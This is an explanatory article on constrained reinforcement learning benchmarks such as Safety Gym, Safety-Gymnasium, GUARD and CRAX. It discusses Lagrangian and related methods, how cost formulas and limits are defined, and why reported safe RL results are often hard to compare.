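# Benchmarks for constrained reinforcement learning and the comparability of safe RL claims

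## What does a constrained reinforcement learning benchmark measure?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second number, the cost, under a limit. The reward measures progress on a task, and the cost measures danger along the way. For example, a robot arm should assemble a part without striking the person beside it. Many researchers call this safe reinforcement learning, or safe RL. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are published collections of simulated tasks that supply both numbers.

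In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei complained in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that papers used different tasks and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods were promising. They released a suite of tasks called Safety Gym to help. Other groups have since published suites with their own tasks and rules, and the complaint still applies.

### One task, two numbers

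In the simplest Safety Gym tasks, a small robot moves on a flat floor with two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. When the robot reaches a goal circle, a new goal appears elsewhere. The floor also has hazards, which are marked circles that the robot can drive through with no physical effect. Each episode ends after 1,000 time steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout for the next one, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route.

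At every step the agent (the learning program that controls the robot) receives sensor readings and picks an action. Its rule for turning readings into actions is the policy, here a neural network that training adjusts. The task gives a small reward for movement towards the goal and a large one for arrival, and the sum of these rewards over an episode is the return. Separately, the task assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot is inside a hazard and 0 to every other step, and the sum of these costs over an episode is the episode cost.

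The two sums conflict because the short way to a goal often runs through a hazard. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted the paths of two trained agents on a newer version of this task. The agent trained with PPO, a standard method that ignores cost, cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode. The agent trained with a constrained method steered around most of the hazards and reached 31. Avoiding hazards usually reduces return by more than this. Across the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym, the constrained version of PPO that Ray and colleagues tested achieved on average about a quarter of plain PPO's return.

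The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With one cost, a policy $\pi$, and reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t$ at step $t$ of an episode of length $T$, define

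$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the constraint is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. (Much of the theory multiplies later terms by a discount factor; the plain sums above are the ones Ray and colleagues evaluate.)

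*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, limits the expected cost per episode to $d = 25$. A robot can therefore spend an average of 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode inside hazards and still count as safe. Because the limit applies to the average over episodes, a policy also meets it by avoiding every hazard in nine episodes and spending 250 steps of the tenth inside one. Stricter kinds of constraint exist, but most benchmark results use this one. Safety Gym supplies the cost at each step, and whoever runs the experiment chooses $d$.

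### Why cost stays apart from reward

A simpler plan would be to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard, then train with any ordinary method, but the only way to find out which penalty produces "at most 25 steps in hazards" is to train an agent and look. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tests this approach on a task called Circle, in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a region narrower than that circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred a massive cost, while with a weight of 5 it avoided the cost but never learned to earn reward.

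Ray and colleagues add that even a well-chosen fixed penalty does not account for how the agent behaves before it reaches its final policy. They also note that safety requirements tend to saturate: below some level of cost, further reductions don't make the system usefully safer. A limit on cost reflects this, whereas a weighted sum of reward and cost keeps favoring lower cost indefinitely.

These are mostly practical arguments. In theory, some penalty weight turns the constrained problem into an equivalent unconstrained one, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, though finding that weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself. Even when cost is kept separate, somebody has to write the cost function, and an agent can satisfy a badly written one while behaving dangerously. Ray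 and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That is a fair answer for the field, but in the usual benchmark the designer writes the cost function by hand, so the agent's safety score is only as good as that function.

### How the methods handle the limit

Most methods in benchmark tables build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO improves a policy in small steps, clipping each update to keep the new policy close to the one that gathered the data. The methods differ in how they handle cost.

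**CPO** (constrained policy optimisation), developed by Achiam and colleagues, predates most of the others and builds on a relative of PPO. It confines each update to a small "trust region" around the current policy and solves an approximate version of the constrained problem there, recomputing the penalty weight each time. If the policy exceeds the limit by so much that the approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering cost.

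**PPO-Lag** carries its penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, from one update to the next. PPO trains the policy on return minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the multiplier then moves according to how far the measured cost lies from the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, which Spoor and colleagues set to 0.035. They start the multiplier at 1.0. The calculation below uses those settings, a limit of 25 and three invented cost measurements.

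| Round | Measured episode cost | Update | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.000 + 0.035 × 35 | 2.225 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.225 + 0.035 × 15 | 2.750 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.750 − 0.035 × 5 | 2.575 |

By the third round the agent is back under the limit, but the penalty multiplier is still more than two and a half times its starting value. If the cost stayed at 20, the multiplier would take nine more rounds to return to 1.0, and the agent could be needlessly conservative throughout. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the open-source safe RL library OmniSafe, warns that a large initial multiplier or step size can leave the agent with low reward, while a small one can let it break the constraint. OmniSafe also lets users choose the optimiser that applies the update, so a real run need not follow this arithmetic exactly.

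**PPO-PID** (CPPO-PID in some libraries) addresses the lag. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) noticed that the ordinary update is integral control, which accumulates past errors and so tends to overshoot and oscillate. Their rule adds one term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to a rise in cost. With both terms set to zero, the method reduces to PPO-Lag.

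**FOCOPS** first finds the best constraint-satisfying update among all possible policies, including those the neural network cannot represent, and then trains the network towards that target (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*). It adjusts its cost weight by nearly the same rule as PPO-Lag, and *CSPO* (2026) accordingly describes it as a primal–dual method, meaning one that adjusts the policy and a multiplier together.

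P3O adds a penalty to PPO's loss that is zero while the estimated cost is within the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a large enough finite penalty weight gives the same optimum as the constraint in the exact version of the problem. They describe one variant that raises the weight during training and another that keeps it fixed, so two programs called P3O may not be the same algorithm.

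PPO-Sauté applies the method from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) to PPO. The method, designed to work with any reinforcement learning algorithm, adds a safety budget to the state that the agent observes and reshapes the objective to match. It aims to satisfy the constraint with probability one, which is stricter than the average-based criterion used in most benchmark tables.

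CRPO does not use a multiplier. According to Tomilin and colleagues, it takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not.

### Reading a table of returns and costs

A typical results table gives each method's average return and average episode cost on each task, measured at the end of training. Both are usually means over several runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Readers need to know the cost limit to judge either figure. Ray and colleagues propose ranking every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. Among the agents that satisfy it, they compare return and also the average cost over the whole of training.

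On a robot-to-goal task with a cost limit of 10, Spoor and colleagues measured a return of 6.62 and a cost of 9.06 for PPO-Lag, and a return of 22.34 and a cost of 27.47 for PPO-PID. PPO-PID is far ahead on return alone, but PPO-Lag ranks higher when policies must meet the cost limit, because PPO-PID's cost was nearly three times that limit.

A hard cut-off has awkward effects near the edge. Suppose two methods produce these results:

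| Method | Return | Cost | Limit of 25 | Limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | wins | feasible, but loses |
| B | 24 | 27 | infeasible | wins |

The policies are identical in both columns, and only the limit differs. The results therefore don't show that B is the better method at a limit of 30. If both methods were trained with a limit of 25, B exceeded it and A stayed within it. With a limit of 30, A might well have reached a higher return by incurring more cost, so a fair comparison at 30 needs new training runs. A and B may also lie on the same return-cost frontier, the curve of the highest return achievable at each level of cost. In that case, neither has learned the task better, and the two differ only in where they lie on the curve.

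The spread across seeds matters as much as the mean, because a CMDP defines feasibility for a single policy, each seed produces a different policy, and a robot is deployed with only one of them. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues report a cost of 24.85 ± 8.39 for PPO-PID over ten seeds. The mean is just under the limit, but with that much spread, some of the individual runs must have exceeded it.

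### What "our method outperforms the baselines" asserts

The P3O paper is a good example because Zhang and colleagues are fairly open about their experimental conditions. In the abstract, they write that P3O "outperforms state-of-the-art algorithms" on both reward and constraint satisfaction. The main comparison supporting this claim tests P3O against CPO, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, with five seeds per method. It uses two tasks: Circle, with a cost limit of 50, and Gather, in which the agent collects apples and avoids bombs, with a limit of 0.5. To keep the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues implemented P3O and FOCOPS on the code base used by Ray and colleagues.

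The full claim is that P3O did better on average over five seeds, on these tasks, in this simulator, at these limits, after this much training, and against rivals tuned to this degree. Other papers repeat a short version that omits almost all of these conditions. Tuning is easily left out. Ray and colleagues caution that their hand-tuned baselines do not show the best that each class of algorithm can do, yet a later paper can beat those numbers and truthfully report a win. "Constraint satisfaction" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the mean or to every run, and to the final policy or to the whole of training. The difference between the final policy and the whole of training can be large. Tomilin and colleagues compared P3O with PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and FOCOPS on eight tasks and found that it had the highest average learning efficiency, but also that it exceeded the limit most during training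 on all but one of them.

"P3O beat FOCOPS on Circle at a limit of 50" is a claim about one task that anyone with the code can check. Concluding that P3O is better than FOCOPS in general extends the claim to tasks and limits that nobody has run. That conclusion requires either evidence from many varied tasks or a reason to think that the tested ones are typical.

Results for constrained policy optimization (CPO) on one benchmark may not hold on another. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO enforced constraints better on Circle and Gather than a method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the opposite on Safety Gym. CPO failed to satisfy the limit fully on virtually every task, while the multiplier methods more or less kept to it. Both findings can be correct because they concern different tasks and slightly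 different versions of CPO. The later study left out a learned predictor of failures that the original had used to tighten its constraint.

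## Which benchmark suites exist, and how are they related?

Most benchmark suites for constrained reinforcement learning descend from Safety Gym, though some of their tasks are older. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues had no standard suite for testing CPO, so they built their own tasks, including Circle and Gather. In the same year Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles on a two-dimensional grid. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden function scores whether it did the job safely. In a CMDP, by contrast, the agent receives the cost and can learn from it. Ray and colleagues point out that only one of the gridworlds tests safe exploration, the problem of avoiding harm while learning.

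By 2019 researchers also disagreed about how to measure safety. Some groups compared cost curves by eye and preferred the method that seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes, as Ray and colleagues describe. Others counted every unsafe state the agent entered during training. Two groups could therefore pick different winners from the same training runs.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym, the response to this disorder, consists of a tool for building tasks and a fixed set of tasks built with it. The fixed set combines three robots with three jobs at three levels of difficulty. The robots are Point (the simple two-control robot described earlier), a wheeled robot called Car, and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. The jobs are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, and push a box to a series of goals. Level 0 has no dangers and is for debugging. Levels 1 and 2 add dangers,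 more densely at level 2, and make up the 18 constrained tasks.

Besides hazards, the dangers include fragile vases that move when the robot touches them, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot shouldn't press. The simulator returns a separate cost for each kind of danger and one combined cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used the combined cost, which is 1 on every step with any unsafe interaction. MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, computes the motion and the collisions.

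Training on all 18 tasks with several seeds takes a lot of compute, so Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six for researchers with less of it. From the start, "results on Safety Gym" could mean all 18 tasks, those six, or another selection.

### The descendants of Safety Gym

Safety Gym has no tasks about speed. In 2020, Zhang, Vuong and Ross tested FOCOPS on tasks that add a speed limit to MuJoCo's standard running robots. These tasks are easy to copy because a standard robot and one speed limit specify almost everything about them.

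*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) gathers tasks from earlier papers into one code base. Circle and Gather come from the CPO paper, and Reach comes from Safety Gym's goal task. In the fourth task, Run, the robot earns reward for running down an avenue and incurs cost for crossing the edges or going too fast. Each task is available for a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", which makes 16 combinations. Gronauer judges safety only at the end of training, reasoning that designers may train a robot in simulation, where accidents do no harm, and need a safe policy only when they move it to the real machine. Ray and colleagues also count the cost incurred during training.

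The most direct successor is Safety-Gymnasium. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, kept the three original robots, adjusted Point and Car to stop them oscillating, and added a racing car and an ant. They also added several kinds of task:

- Circle, which Safety Gym had included only for debugging.
- Speed-limited running.
- Tasks in which the agent sees only camera images.
- Tasks in which several agents each control part of one body.
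- A pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball, with a cost for bending a finger joint outside a permitted range.

They tested 16 algorithms on 54 of the suite's tasks.

Tasks can change within one suite, as the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks did. According to the *Safe Velocity* documentation, each limit is half the top speed that PPO reaches after a million training steps. Between versions 0 and 1, the limit roughly doubled for the one-legged Hopper, from 0.373 to 0.740, rose more than fourfold for the Swimmer, and fell by 40% for the Humanoid. A score on "Hopper Velocity" is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

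*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with robot arms, a drone and several walking robots. It also adds hazards that float in three-dimensional space and "ghosts", which are hazards that drift towards the robot. In one new task the robot chases moving targets, and in another it keeps them out of a protected area. GUARD defines 72 tasks, and the paper reports results for 45 of them, with the cost limit set at zero.

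DSRL, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023, contains recorded experience from existing tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Researchers use it for offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't try new actions.

CRAX, from 2026, partially rebuilds Safety-Gymnasium on MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. It takes three navigation tasks and the speed-limited task from Safety-Gymnasium. At the easiest level, the speed limits match version 1 of Safety-Gymnasium to two decimal places, and the harder levels reduce them to three quarters and then half of those values. Tomilin and colleagues also devised four new tasks: a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, a two-legged robot avoids stepping in hazards, a six-legged robot walks with some of its feet off the ground, and an arm reaches for a target. They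 deliberately made the inherited navigation tasks harder, and they warn that absolute scores on those tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

### Suites from other fields

Other suites have little or no connection with Safety Gym. Yuan and colleagues released safe-control-gym in 2022 for research on learning and control engineering. According to Ji and colleagues, its users can specify constraints and disturb a robot's inputs, states and inertial properties. Zhao and colleagues object that it supports only very simple dynamics, such as a pole balanced on a cart and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. This may be an advantage for control engineers, since simple dynamics are easier to analyse.

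MetaDrive, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, is a driving simulator for reinforcement learning in general. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* documentation defines the reward as

$$R = c_1 R_{\text{driving}} + c_2 R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{termination}}.$$

The first term measures progress along the lane from one step to the next. The second is the car's speed as a fraction of its maximum, 80 km/h, and the third is added once, when the episode ends. Because the reward favours speed directly, a cautious driver gets a lower return even on an empty road.

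HASARD, by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), is a suite built on ViZDoom, a research platform made from the video game Doom. Its agents must learn from images. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) present nine problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. They argue that robotics benchmarks have limited relevance to energy systems, manufacturing and supply chains, where decisions often mix whole-number choices with continuous quantities.

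### The suites side by side

The limits below are the ones each suite's creators used in their own experiments. A dash marks an unconfirmed value. The table does not list every suite.

| Suite | Year | Parent | Domain | Form of cost | Limit | Steps per episode | Physics back-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | 2017 | None | Grid puzzles | Hidden safety score | None | – | None |
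| Safety Gym | 2019 | None | Robot navigation | 0 or 1 per step | 25 | 1,000 | MuJoCo |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 2022 | CPO tasks, Safety Gym | Navigation, running | Leaving a zone, touching bombs or obstacles, speeding | Varies by task | – | PyBullet |
| safe-control-gym | 2022 | None | Cart-pole, quadrotors | User-specified constraints | – | – | PyBullet |
| MetaDrive | 2022 | None | Driving | – | – | – | Bullet |
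| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | Safety Gym | Navigation, running, robot hands | Mostly 0 or 1 per step | 25 | 1,000 (Ant Velocity) | MuJoCo, Isaac Gym |
| GUARD | 2023 | Safety Gym | Navigation, chasing, defending | Entering or touching a hazard | 0 | Up to 1,000 | MuJoCo |
| DSRL | 2023 | Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym, MetaDrive | Recorded data | As in parent | – | As in parent | As in parent |
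| HASARD | 2025 | None | First-person game | – | – | – | ViZDoom |
| SafeOR-Gym | 2025 | None | Operations research | – | – | – | None |
| CRAX | 2026 | Safety-Gymnasium | Navigation, walking, reaching | 0 or 1, or graded by severity | 25 | 200 to 2,000 | MJX |

Even matching entries may not be comparable. Safety Gym and CRAX both use a cost limit of 25, but a CRAX episode may last 200 steps or 2,000, and some CRAX costs are fractions that grow as the robot goes deeper into a hazard.

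### Why new suites kept appearing

Some of the causes were mundane, including software licensing. Gronauer chose the free simulator PyBullet because most existing frameworks depended on proprietary software such as MuJoCo. By the time the report came out in January 2022, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the code. Gronauer acknowledges in a footnote that the original motivation had largely gone, but the suite kept PyBullet and its own versions of the tasks.

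Safety Gym is hard to maintain because it accesses MuJoCo through mujoco-py, software that received no updates or support after 2021 and works only with particular compiler versions. Ji and colleagues removed this dependency, so a single command installs Safety-Gymnasium. Easier installation is probably the best reason for a new suite, since a benchmark that is hard to install can't remain a common standard for long. Ji and colleagues also changed the robot parameters, which replacing mujoco-py did not require.

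CRAX was built mainly for speed. Most safe RL suites run their simulations on ordinary processors (CPUs), while graphics processors (GPUs) can simulate thousands of copies of a task at once. Tomilin and colleagues timed three tasks shared by CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 simulated steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on one task and about a million on the other two, though Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies. They estimate that the full set of experiments in the CRAX paper would take two weeks with CRAX and nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Few groups would spend a year on one comparison, so papers that use slow suites test fewer seeds and fewer tasks.

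Researchers also replace tasks that no longer separate good methods from bad ones. Ji and colleagues call the differences in return between methods on their speed-limited tasks "negligible", but their results support this only on some tasks. On the Ant task, seven of the eight constrained methods finished with returns between 3,071 and 3,297. On the two-legged Walker2d, all eight stayed within the cost limit but their returns ranged from 1,698 to 3,210, so this task still separates the methods.

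GUARD's ghosts may help tasks distinguish between methods. When Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with ghosts, the gap in cost between two of their constrained methods widened, but they averaged only two seeds per result, so the finding is suggestive at best. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tried to avoid early saturation by giving every task three difficulty levels. Most existing methods should learn something useful at the lowest level, and the highest should leave plenty of room for improvement.

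The remaining motive for new suites is coverage, but their descriptions of rival suites deserve some scepticism. Zhao and colleagues list limited support for modern safe RL algorithms among the weaknesses of Safety-Gymnasium. Yet its companion library, SafePO, has 16 algorithms, while their own suite, GUARD, has eight, including one that ignores cost. The complaint about a narrow choice of robots and hazards is fairer, because Safety Gym has no drones or arms and its hazards are all on or near the floor. Ramanujam and colleagues have the strongest case of this kind, because a supply chain can't be modelled in Safety Gym just by adding another robot.

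### Which suites do papers use?

Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe RL with continuous control, meaning tasks in which the actions are quantities such as motor forces. They give no count, so this is an informed impression. Two papers from late 2025 that propose new methods, *SB-TRPO* and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, both report experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, and the latter describes the suite as "standardized and widely used". These papers fit that impression, but two are far too few to rank the suites by popularity. Work on driving or offline learning presumably relies more on MetaDrive or DSRL.

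Two papers can also both report results on Safety-Gymnasium without their numbers being directly comparable. *SB-TRPO* covers eight tasks: Point and Car on the harder versions of Circle, Push and Goal, plus speed-limited running for Hopper and Swimmer. It sets the cost limit at zero because its method targets "almost-sure" safety, meaning no violations with probability one. Ji and colleagues used a limit of 25 and a much larger set of tasks.

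The suite's name also causes confusion. *SB-TRPO* describes Safety Gymnasium as a suite that OpenAI introduced in 2019 and that Ji and colleagues have since maintained and extended. This is a reasonable account of its history, but it could lead a reader to treat scores from 2019 as baselines for the current software, even though Point and Car have changed since then.

### Is it good to have many suites?

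Methods behave differently on different problems, so Zhao and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs many kinds of robot, task and constraint. Gronauer tested methods on the 16 tasks of Bullet-Safety-Gym and found no single choice of settings that kept costs under control on all of them, which an experiment on one task would not have shown. FOCOPS did best on CRAX's navigation tasks and worst on its forward-walking tasks, so a suite with only navigation tasks would overstate its performance.

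Having several suites also protects against overfitting by researchers, who may adjust a method until it wins on tasks that everybody has used for years. A new suite tests established methods on tasks for which nobody has yet tuned them. Safety Gym shuffles its layouts, which prevents an agent from memorising a particular one, but researchers can still overfit because the robots, rewards and kinds of danger stay the same. Ray and colleagues did not reserve any layouts for final testing, although their tool allows it.

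The argument against having many suites is that results become harder to compare and easier to cherry-pick. In 2022 Gronauer complained that many papers "test only a tailored set of environments" and that inconsistent use of benchmarks hampers comparison. Ray and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2019, before there were several suites to choose from. New suites have not solved the problem, although safe-control-gym, Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD all have "unified" in their full titles.

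A simple calculation shows why selection matters. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance alone decides which of them wins on each of five suites. The probability that a given method wins on at least one is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%.$$

Anyone who runs all five suites and reports only the most favourable result can almost always claim a win. Outcomes on real suites are not independent coin tosses, and most researchers probably choose their tasks before they see the results. But a reader who sees results from one suite usually can't tell how the researchers chose it.

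The existing suites also overlap in their tasks. Safety Gym, Bullet-Safety-Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX all have a task in which a robot travels to a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. The Circle task, which began in the CPO paper, reappears in Bullet-Safety-Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX. Winning on the goal task in three of these suites is therefore closer to passing one test than three. The three scores are still not directly comparable, because the suites differ in their robots, hazards or simulators.

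Diversity is therefore a much stronger argument for SafeOR-Gym or MetaDrive than for another version of robot navigation. Researchers who want a new robot or kind of obstacle could often add it to an existing suite, which is what Safety Gym's task builder was for. A new domain that needs its own simulator can still use a standard interface to existing algorithms. Ramanujam and colleagues fitted SafeOR-Gym to the OmniSafe library's interface, so researchers can test the library's algorithms on planning problems without rewriting them.

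## What counts as a cost, and when is it counted?

Benchmark suites differ in how they compute the cost at each step. Some count the steps a robot spends in danger, while others measure how serious each violation is. The same robot behavior can therefore produce different episode costs.

### The formulas in use

The combined cost that Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym is 1 on any unsafe step, however many things go wrong, and 0 otherwise. A robot that stands in a hazard while touching a vase incurs the same cost as one that only stands in the hazard. The simulator can add up the separate costs instead.

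Ji and colleagues object that a flag discards information. A robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that hits it hard, and a learning algorithm can't tell one violation from several at once. This is a fair point about learning, but a flag is much easier to interpret, because an episode cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. Graded costs also need weights that somebody has to choose. Ji and colleagues use flags too, for Circle, speed-limited running and the robot hands. In one of the hand tasks, the cost is 1 whether one finger joint is out of range or three are.

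CRAX uses a wider variety of cost formulas. In the table below, which omits the constant weights, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the distance to the centre of hazard $i$, and $r_i$ is that hazard's radius.

| What incurs the cost | Cost per step | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | $\mathbf{1}[\text{anything unsafe}]$ | Safety Gym's fixed tasks |
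| Touching hazards | $\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{contact with hazard } i]$ | Solid hazards in CRAX Goal and Push |
| Depth inside hazards | $\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - d_i/r_i)$ | Round zones in CRAX Goal and Push |
| Stepping in hazards, or falling | $\sum_i [\max(0,\, 1 - d_i/r_i)]^2 + \mathbf{1}[\text{fell}]$, using the deepest foot | CRAX Pathway |
| Speeding | $\mathbf{1}[v > v_{\text{limit}}]$ | Safety-Gymnasium, and CRAX by default |
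| Excess speed | $\max(0,\, v - v_{\text{limit}})$ | Optional in CRAX |
| Excess height | $\max(0,\, h - h_{\max})/\delta$ | CRAX Height |
| Forbidden feet on the floor | $\sum_f \mathbf{1}[\text{foot } f \text{ touches the floor}]$ | CRAX Lift |

The two speed formulas can give very different totals. At the easiest level of CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, the limit is 1.41 metres per second. Suppose the humanoid runs at 1.51 metres per second for 250 steps and stays under the limit for the rest of the episode. With weights of 1, the speeding flag adds 1 for each step over the limit, for an episode cost of 250. The excess-speed formula adds 0.1 for each of those steps, for a cost of 25.

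In Pathway, falling incurs a cost. Without it, the robot could avoid all later costs by falling, since a fall ends the episode. The speed-limited tasks have no such cost, so a humanoid that falls on its first stride can finish with an episode cost at or near zero. Its return will be very low, but it would rank among the safest agents in a table that reported only costs.

In Lift, the six-legged robot has to keep two feet off the ground at the first level, three at the second and four at the third. Since the formula adds up the forbidden feet that touch the ground, standing on all six incurs twice as much cost per step at the third level as at the first. Part of any rise in cost between levels may therefore come from the formula rather than from worse behaviour.

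Gronauer describes the costs in Bullet-Safety-Gym in words, without equations. In the Run task, the costs for speeding are "additional" to those for crossing the edges, which suggests that the two are added together. Readers have to get the exact amounts from the code.

Verbal descriptions of a cost can also mislead. In their main text, Ji and colleagues describe the cost in the speed-limited tasks as the robot's speed, but their appendix defines it as the speeding flag. Their results fit the appendix. The ant trained with PPO-Lag earned a return above 3,000 on a task that rewards running, with a cost of only 5.43 over a 1,000-step episode. If speed were the cost, the ant would have to have stood almost still. Their description of Circle also differs from their formula. The description attaches a cost to crossing the wall, while the formula assigns 1 to every step outside it. A robot that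 crosses once and stays out for 100 steps would have a cost of 1 under the description and 100 under the formula.

Benchmarks assign no cost to some events that look dangerous. The easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task contains one vase that the robot can hit at no cost, and Safety-Gymnasium has the same exemption. In CRAX's Push task, the robot must avoid the hazards, but the block it pushes may pass through them.

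The total cost also depends on the length of a time step. In CRAX, a step lasts 0.008 seconds for the Point robot and 0.05 seconds for the Ant. If each step in a danger zone adds a cost of 1, one second there adds 125 for the Point robot and 20 for the Ant. A cost limit of 25 therefore allows the Point robot 0.2 seconds in the zone and the Ant 1.25 seconds.

### One path, three totals

Suppose a robot moves in a straight line through the centres of two overlapping circular hazards, A and B, at 1 metre per step. Each hazard has a radius of 2.5 metres, and their centres are 3 metres apart. The table shows the path's cost using a flag, a count of the hazards that contain the robot, and CRAX's depth formula, all with weights of 1.

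| Step | Distance to A | Distance to B | Flag | Count | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **10** | **5.2** |

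At step 5, for example, the robot is 1 metre from the centre of A and 2 metres from the centre of B. The depth cost is $(1 - 1/2.5) + (1 - 2/2.5) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$.

If the robot makes this crossing three times in an episode, its cost is 24 with the flag, 30 with the count and 15.6 with the depth formula. At a limit of 25, the robot is unsafe by the count and safe by the other two measures. That limit allows three crossings per episode with the flag, two with the count and four with the depth formula.

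The formula also affects what the agent learns. Suppose the robot shifts its path 2 metres to one side, so that it only clips the edges of the hazards. The flag total falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, while the depth total falls by 84%, from 5.2 to about 0.8. An agent trained on depth benefits greatly from a partial detour, whereas an agent trained on the flag has much less reason to change course until it can miss the hazards altogether. Two suites could therefore rank the same methods differently just because one of them lowers the cost much more for partial avoidance.

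### What the limit applies to

Once a task has a cost formula, researchers must decide what to limit. The usual choice is expected episode cost. Tomilin and colleagues list chance, almost-sure and per-step constraints as alternatives, citing a 2024 survey of constraint formulations by Wachi, Shen and Sui. Ray and colleagues also describe a constraint on the worst cases.

- A **chance constraint** limits how often the episode cost may exceed some amount: $P(\sum_t c_t > C) \le \delta$.
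- A constraint on **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth.
- An **almost-sure constraint** requires the total to stay within the limit with probability one.
- A **per-step constraint** limits the cost at each step or in each state, whatever the total.

The differences appear when costs vary between episodes. A steady policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode has the same average cost as an erratic one that incurs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth.

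| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Met (20) | Met (20) |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | Met (0%) | Broken (10%) |
| Worst tenth averages at most 25 | Met (20) | Broken (200) |
| Every episode at most 25 | Met | Broken |
| No cost at any step | Broken | Broken |

A per-step constraint can be looser than a limit on total episode cost. With graded costs, a limit of 0.5 per step would let a robot sit in the shallow part of a hazard for all 1,000 steps at a cost of 0.4 per step. Its episode cost would be 400, far above the usual limit of 25.

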